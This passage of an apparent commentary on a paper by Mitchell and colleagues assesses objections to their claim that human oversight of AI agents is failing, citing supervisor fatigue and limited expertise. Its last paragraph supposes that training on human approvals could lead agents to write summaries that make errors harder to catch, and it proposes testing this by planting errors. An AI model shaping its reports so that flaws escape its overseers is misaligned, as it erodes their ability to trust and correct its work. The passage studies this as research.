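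Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people have to authorize an agent's actions rather than evaluate a search engine's results, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Developers who plan carefully and divide up the work are already adapting, though perhaps not enough.

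Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second view, that better explanations and tools will solve the problem. But they argue that people need judgment to use an explanation, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or for expertise a supervisor lacks. This is their best reply because it fits the evidence that people often overlook information already in front of them.

The third is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on the same tired, easily satisfied people. The second point relies on their feedback loop, which is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by planting errors in agents' work and checking whether, after further training on people's approvals, the agents' summaries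 make the errors harder to catch.
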